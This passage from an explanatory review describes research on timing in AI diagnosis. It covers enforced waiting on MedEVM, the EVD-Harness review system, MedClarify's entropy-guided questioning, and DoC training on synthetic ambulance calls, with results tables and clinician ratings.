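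### Blocking early answers

The most direct test uses MedEVM, in which each case has a sufficiency boundary. Feng and colleagues took the cases that a model had answered before this boundary and reran them from the beginning. Whenever the model tried to answer too soon, it received the next observation instead. The researchers left the blocked diagnosis out of the conversation so the model couldn't build on it. At the boundary, they lifted the block without telling the model that the evidence was now sufficient. The model could then answer or keep waiting.

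The table gives each model's accuracy on the cases it had answered early, with unanswered cases counted as wrong. The last column averages the gain over all 1,050 cases.

| Model | Cases answered early | Accuracy when free to answer (%) | Accuracy when made to wait (%) | Gain over all cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 1,041 | 10.4 | 55.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 825 | 19.4 | 67.8 | 38.0 |
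| Qwen3, 32 billion | 371 | 32.6 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 522 | 32.6 | 76.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 431 | 43.2 | 81.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 384 | 47.1 | 82.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2 | 69.4 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 166 | 45.8 | 79.5 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 178 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 5.3 |

Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, 33% to 51% of the cases went from wrong to right, and only 2% to 6% went from right to wrong. So in at least a third of the cases, the model could diagnose the patient but had answered too soon. Among cases answered exactly one turn before the boundary, the share with the right diagnosis ranked first after the next observation was 20 to 33 percentage points higher than the share answered correctly without it.

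The models still failed in 17% to 44% of these cases even with sufficient evidence, so early answering was not their only fault. Some of these failures, including about a fifth of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, were cases left unanswered.

Clinics could not use this method, because someone must know the whole case to mark the boundary. In MINT, Fang and colleagues asked the question last, which requires no boundary but prevents the model from helping early in the conversation.

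### Checking a diagnosis before passing it on

Feng and colleagues also built EVD-Harness, a version that doesn't need the boundary. This program runs an existing model without retraining it and decides whether to release the model's diagnosis. It relies on a wiki that a language model compiled from published case reports. The wiki records which illnesses doctors found hard to tell apart, what those illnesses have in common and which finding distinguished them. For the man with a fungus ball in his ear, a useful entry would record that fluid behind the eardrum can cause the same hearing loss, but that only a fungus ball explains fungal threads in a tissue sample. The wiki excludes the case reports used in MedEVM and several other tests.

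At each turn, the program works through these steps:

1. It adds the new observation to a complete list of the evidence and looks up wiki pages on the candidate diagnoses.
2. It gives the model the evidence, the pages, the candidates and the program's last two actions. The model either waits or proposes a diagnosis.
3. If the model proposes one, the same model reviews it in a separate conversation. The review has to explain which findings favour this diagnosis over the others, name any missing information that could change the choice, and quote the patient's record.
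4. The program checks that each quotation matches the record word for word, and allows one attempt to repair a faulty quotation.
5. It passes the diagnosis on only if the review accepted it, found nothing important missing and included valid quotations. Otherwise it waits for the next observation.

The fourth step catches invented evidence, but it can't show that a real finding supports the diagnosis. That judgement still comes from the model that made the proposal.

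The figures below are percentages of cases, without and then with the harness.

| Model | Correct | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 |
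| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 |

The harness raised accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 points. Reordering the evidence changed the outcome in 28.5% to 44.5% of cases without the harness and in 0.9% to 4.5% with it.

Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most. It went from leaving most cases unanswered to answering nearly all of them, but its rate of early answers hardly changed, so the gain had little to do with preventing early answers. In a separate test on 200 cases, Feng and colleagues changed the set-up without using the wiki or the review. When they showed Claude only its last two actions instead of all of them, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 46.5%. When they also changed the format and handling of its replies, accuracy reached 75.0%. The complete harness scored 86.5% on the same cases, so more than three quarters of the gain came from these technical changes.

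Seeing a long record of its own waiting may make a model more likely to keep waiting. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could see only two of its earlier actions, the share of the 200 cases it left unanswered fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. But its accuracy rose by only four points, so most of the extra answers must have been wrong or offset by new errors on other cases.

For the four models other than Claude, the technical changes together slightly lowered accuracy, and the gains came from the wiki and the review. Feng and colleagues tested each part separately on the same 200 cases. The table shows the percentage of cases that the models answered too early.

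| Model | Neither | Review only | Wiki only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 52.5 | 47.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0 | 63.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 50.5 | 39.5 | 23.0 | 14.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5 | 46.5 | 27.0 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.5 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 |

In every model except Claude, the wiki prevented far more early answers than the review did. A model that checks its own diagnosis without outside information apparently accepts it most of the time. Reading about similar illnesses may help because it brings up alternatives the model hadn't considered. Doctors are also usually advised to consider alternatives to avoid premature closure.

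But the content of the pages explains only part of the effect. When the researchers kept the review and gave Qwen3.8-27B randomly chosen wiki pages, the model answered later and its rate of wrong early answers fell from 26.0% to 12.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 64.0%. Pages chosen to match the case and arranged to contrast the candidate diagnoses raised accuracy to 72.0%, and the full wiki raised it to 75.5%.

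The review helps only when more evidence is coming. On a set of questions that presented each case all at once, all five models scored 2 to 8 points higher with the wiki alone than with the wiki and the review.

EVD-Harness is closer to practical use than the enforced wait, but it needs a list of ten candidates that includes the right diagnosis. It may also call the model more than once for each observation. Claude Opus 4.8 may have had an advantage because it was one of the models that marked the sufficiency boundaries.

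### Asking until one diagnosis stands out

A model that questions the patient has to decide what to ask and when to stop. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) bases both decisions on explicit probabilities. A language model first lists possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each. It then writes questions that could rule out the leading diagnosis, support a less likely one or explore something new. The system asks a simulated patient the question that should reduce uncertainty most, then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. It repeats this until one diagnosis meets preset confidence thresholds.

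The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

H = − sum over diagnoses of p(d) × log₂ p(d)

With the invented probabilities for the confused woman (55% stroke, 25% low blood sugar and 20% overdose), entropy is 1.44 bits. Checking her face for a droop would leave 1.14 bits on average, and measuring her blood glucose would leave 0.77, so the glucose test is the better choice. MedClarify adjusts the measure to treat similar illnesses as partly the same, so uncertainty between two kinds of pneumonia counts for less than uncertainty between pneumonia and a heart attack.

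Wong and colleagues tested the system on 469 cases after hiding information of every kind, from symptoms to scans. With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was 26.9 points higher than when the model answered immediately, but only 5.7 points higher than when it asked questions without this method, so most of the gain came from asking questions at all. Without the method, the model asked slightly more questions per case (9.8 versus 9.0), so its lower accuracy didn't come from stopping sooner. This makes the result better evidence about choosing questions than about early answers.

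The explicit updates also improved calibration, lowering expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.16, though some of the improvement may come from the system's rescaling of the model's confidence scores. Wong and colleagues argue that the scores only have to rank the diagnoses sensibly. That may be enough for choosing a question, but a decision to stop at a threshold also depends on the size of the scores, and an overconfident model would stop too soon. The simulated patients gave clear yes-or-no answers, which real patients often don't.

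### Training on synthetic ambulance calls

Training a model requires many conversations. In *EMSDialog*, Ge and colleagues had only 149 staged ambulance calls and kept 60 for testing. They therefore used Qwen3-32B to write about 4,400 synthetic calls based on anonymised reports from a regional ambulance agency in the United States.

The model first planned each call as a sequence of topics, with facts from the report attached to each one. It then wrote the dialogue and revised it to sound more natural. If a medic called the patient "combative" in the draft, the revision might show the patient shouting or resisting instead. Separate programs compared the medical terms with those in the report, checked the order of topics and returned faulty drafts for correction. An emergency medical professional reviewed 43 of the calls and judged 91% of the utterances realistic, compared with 45% for calls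 the model wrote from the reports without these steps.

Ge and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the diagnosis. The figures are percentages for the 60 test calls.

| Training data | First accuracy | Last accuracy | Edit overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 60.2 | 83.5 |
| 89 staged calls | 60.0 | 67.2 | 58.3 |
| Synthetic calls | 74.7 | 78.9 | 34.8 |
| Both | 76.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 |

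Training on both sets doubled the accuracy of the model's first diagnosis and made later changes less wasteful. The model became less overconfident because its first diagnosis was right more often, while its average confidence in that diagnosis barely changed, from 89% to 87%.

Ge and colleagues describe their method as training on partial conversations, but they used only the five longest prefixes of each call. In a call of average length, even the shortest of these contains about 96% of the conversation. They never trained the model on the opening of a call paired with an instruction to defer, and at test time it still committed whenever a probability reached 0.5.

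A similar version of the model, trained on the same calls but only in complete form, learned little about waiting. It first answered 9.5% of the way through a call, about three utterances later than the untrained model, which first answered at 7.0%. Its first answers were correct 75.3% of the time, up from 37.8% for the untrained model, although they were based on almost the same amount of evidence.

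Some of that improvement could come from medical knowledge, such as how particular emergencies begin. The model could also have learned which diagnoses are common, or the wording that typically goes with them. The 89 staged training calls come from the same collections as the test calls, so the two sets may share scenarios. However, adding the staged calls to the synthetic ones raised first accuracy by only two points.

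The weakness of this training is clearer in *DoC*, where Ge and colleagues repeated it with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, masked diagnosis names and only synthetic calls. The model's last diagnosis was right in 75.6% of the test calls, but its first was right in only 53.9%. It could usually diagnose a complete call but often answered too early.

### Training a model to defer

Training a model to defer is difficult mainly because the labels on the calls don't show when each diagnosis became clear. DoC, the training method the paper is named after, estimates this point.

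Ge and colleagues first mark an early zone in each call, which covers the dispatch message, the introductions and the patient's main complaint. They then train a model on complete calls and have it diagnose each later prefix eight times. The commitment boundary is the first of these prefixes where at least six of the eight diagnoses are right both there and at every later prefix. Including the later prefixes rules out a lucky guess that the model soon changes. If no prefix qualifies, the boundary is the end of the call.

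Next, they retrain the model on the prefixes from each boundary onward and estimate the boundaries again. Training on shorter prefixes can help the model identify some diagnoses sooner. They accept a new round only if, on separate validation calls, accuracy has not fallen and the average boundary has moved earlier by more than 0.5% of the call's length. Over three rounds, the average moved from 26.8% of the way through the call to 22.5%. The fourth round did not meet the criteria.

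DoC's boundary marks the point at which one small model can reliably name the diagnosis, whereas MedEVM's depends on whether the evidence rules out the other candidates. A stronger model might place DoC's boundary earlier, and so might a model that has learned quirks of the synthetic calls.

Every prefix before the boundary gets the label "defer", and every later one gets the diagnosis. Ge and colleagues first train the model to reproduce these labels (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight complete runs for each call and training makes the better-scoring runs more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from what it learned in the supervised step.

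### What the rewards favour

The score for each run is the sum of three rewards. Write c for the prefix of the first commitment, e for the last prefix of the early zone, b for the commitment boundary and T for the last prefix. With the values that Ge and colleagues chose, the timeliness reward is:

- −1 for any commitment in the early zone, right or wrong
- −(c − e)/(b − e) for a correct commitment after the early zone and up to the boundary
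- −1 − (c − b)/(T − b) for a correct commitment after the boundary
- 0 for a wrong commitment after the early zone
- −2 for never committing, if the boundary comes before the last prefix

The accuracy reward is 1 if the first diagnosis is right, −4.5 if it is wrong and −1.5 if the model never commits. The stability reward is the average score over every prefix from the first commitment onward, where the correct diagnosis scores 1 and a wrong diagnosis or a deferral scores −1. It is 0 if the model never commits.

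Suppose a call has 50 prefixes, the early zone ends at prefix 6 and the boundary is at prefix 12.

| Run | Timeliness | Accuracy | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 9 and stays right | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right at 4 and stays right | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right at 20 and stays right | −1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Never commits | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Wrong at 9, right from 20 onward | 0 | −4.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 |
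| Wrong at 9 and stays wrong | 0 | −4.5 | −1 | −5.5 |

In the run that starts wrong and is right from prefix 20, the model is wrong at 11 prefixes and right at 31, so its stability reward is (31 − 11)/42, or about 0.5. Its total is lower than the score for silence, and would be however quickly the model corrected itself. A wrong first diagnosis subtracts 4.5 from the total and keeps the stability reward below 1, so the total is always below −3.5.

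These numbers can be used to work out how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose it has a leading diagnosis at prefix 9 and would know the answer for certain at prefix 20. Waiting would score 0.8. Answering at prefix 9 would score 1.5 if the diagnosis is right and −4.0 if it is wrong, so answering then is better on average only if the chance of being right is above about 87%.

### Results with a small model

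Ge and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table compares their method with other ways of training the same model. The figures are percentages for the 60 staged calls, averaged over three runs.

| Training | First-commit accuracy | Accuracy at the end | First-correct earliness | Post-commit error | Edit overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last five prefixes | 53.9 | 75.6 | 70.1 | 24.7 | 42.1 |
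| CaRT | 61.1 | 74.4 | 37.0 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| R-Tuning | 70.0 | 77.2 | 65.4 | 25.1 | 31.7 |
| DoC, supervised step only | 74.4 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| DoC, both steps | 76.7 | 80.0 | 66.1 | 16.4 | 20.5 |

DoC had a slightly lower post-commit error than the much larger untrained models, including Claude Opus 5, although Claude's first diagnosis was right more often. On the history-taking interviews, DoC's first diagnosis was right 51.2% of the time, and after committing it was wrong 48.3% of the time.

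CaRT, which Liu, Qu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one model to decide when to stop gathering evidence and another to make the diagnosis. The first model is trained on pairs of examples, one with enough information and one without. Ge and colleagues tested a version that left out the original method's optional reinforcement learning step. It named the correct diagnosis much later than DoC, and its first diagnosis was less accurate. Its diagnosis model had been trained only on complete calls, which may have left it poorly prepared for partial ones.

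R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say whether it is sure of its answer, came closer to DoC. DoC was ahead in first-commit accuracy by only about four calls, but the difference in post-commit error was larger.

Ge and colleagues also removed parts of DoC to see what each contributed, using a single run for each comparison. In one test, they replaced the estimated boundaries with a fixed point in every call and trained the model with the supervised step only. The best fixed point, 20% of the way through, gave a first-commit accuracy of 73.3%, close to the 75.0% with estimated boundaries. But the model committed later, after 43.4% of the call on average, compared with 23.2% with estimated boundaries. With the fixed point at 10%, it committed about as early as with estimated boundaries, but its accuracy was only 65.0%.

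When the researchers labelled the first half of every call "defer", first-commit accuracy fell to 26.7%, largely because the model often never committed to an answer, even after the complete call. Training to defer therefore has to be limited, and the examples have to show the model when to stop waiting.

The reinforcement learning step couldn't replace the supervised one. On its own, it led to early correct diagnoses in many calls, but first-commit accuracy was only 41.7%. With both steps, removing the timeliness reward delayed correct diagnoses, and removing the stability reward raised post-commit error from 18.7% to 24.2%. First-commit accuracy stayed similar in both cases, so scoring only the first answer would not have revealed these effects.

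The trained model was also stable when it was wrong. In the run that Ge and colleagues analysed in detail, its first diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the 60 calls, and it ended with the right one in only three of those. It never committed to a diagnosis in four other calls, and in the remaining 45 its first and last diagnoses were both right.

Training also did not teach DoC to recognise most of its own errors. Ge and colleagues made it name a best guess at every prefix, as they had done with the untrained models. Where that guess was wrong, DoC had originally deferred only 34.7% of the time, little more than Claude Opus 5 at 32.5%. The stability reward partly explains this, because it penalises the model for deferring again after it first commits, even when its current diagnosis is wrong.

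### Whether a clinician would agree

The clinician who had diagnosed the same calls also rated DoC's output after listening to the recordings. They judged 35 of the 60 runs helpful, 5 neutral and 20 harmful. The main reason for the 25 neutral or harmful ratings was a wrong diagnosis in 11 runs, bad timing in 6, never committing to a diagnosis in 4 and changing the diagnosis in 4. Only 15 runs began with a wrong diagnosis or never had one, so at least 10 of the 45 that began and ended with the correct diagnosis were not rated helpful.

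In one of these, a man had chest pain, and the model's first diagnosis, a suspected heart problem, was correct. It then alternated between that diagnosis and deferring, and twice switched to cardiac arrest although the patient was still talking. It ended on the right diagnosis, but the clinician rated the run harmful because the model's changing answers made it hard to rely on.

The ratings don't show whether never committing to a diagnosis is better than making an early mistake and later correcting it, because the clinician rated a run of each kind harmful on a three-point scale. In a stroke case, DoC diagnosed a head injury because the patient had the worst headache of her life. It kept that diagnosis for more than 50 utterances, including after the crew had noticed weakness on her left side, and then changed it to stroke. The clinician rated this run harmful because it could have misdirected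 the crew's assessment. DoC's rewards would give it about −4.0, or −5.0 if the first answer fell in the early zone. In the other run, the model never committed to a diagnosis, although the patient had a history of sugar problems and a blood glucose of 52.

A clinic would probably want the penalties to depend on the illness. A wrong suggestion matters more if it could lead to a risky treatment, and silence matters more if the crew is unlikely to think of the diagnosis. DoC uses the same penalties for every illness, and Ge and colleagues fixed them in advance instead of deriving them from the harm each mistake would do.

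The clinician's ratings also conflict with DoC's rewards on timing. A correct guess in the early zone earns 1.0, as much as a correct answer at the boundary and more than any later one. In a heatstroke case, DoC named the correct diagnosis at the fourth utterance, when the patient had mentioned only burning up and shivering and a medic had noticed some sunburn. The clinician rated this harmful because an infection could cause the same symptoms. In another case, the model named a stroke only after the crew had, and the clinician rated that neutral.

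These are the opinions of one clinician, who knew the correct diagnosis when rating each run. Knowing it could have made a wrong suggestion look more obviously wrong, or a delay less excusable, than it would have seemed during the call.

### What waiting costs in an emergency

The late stroke diagnosis shows how a cautious model can answer too late to be useful. By utterance 64 of 254, the crew had found weakness on the left side of the patient's body and face, and trouble with her speech. At utterance 126, her glucose reading was normal enough to make low blood sugar an unlikely explanation. The model waited until utterance 170 to give the correct diagnosis. The crew no longer needed it by then, as one of them was telling the patient that she might be having a stroke.

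Such delays were uncommon. On average, DoC committed before the crew named the diagnosis in about 93% of the calls, and in most of the rest it never committed. A model that waited for MedEVM's standard of proof would be late far more often, because that proof often comes from advanced tests that ambulance crews can't do.

In both the late stroke case and the case of low blood sugar, the crew recognised the problem without the model. They gave the patient with low blood sugar oral glucose while the model was still deferring. These crews therefore missed a useful suggestion because the model waited, but the wait did not delay treatment. Waiting could do much more harm if a crew had overlooked the right diagnosis and the model had enough evidence to name it. Ge and colleagues measured delay in utterances, not minutes, and nobody treated a patient with the model's help, so their results can't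 show how much harm such a delay would do.
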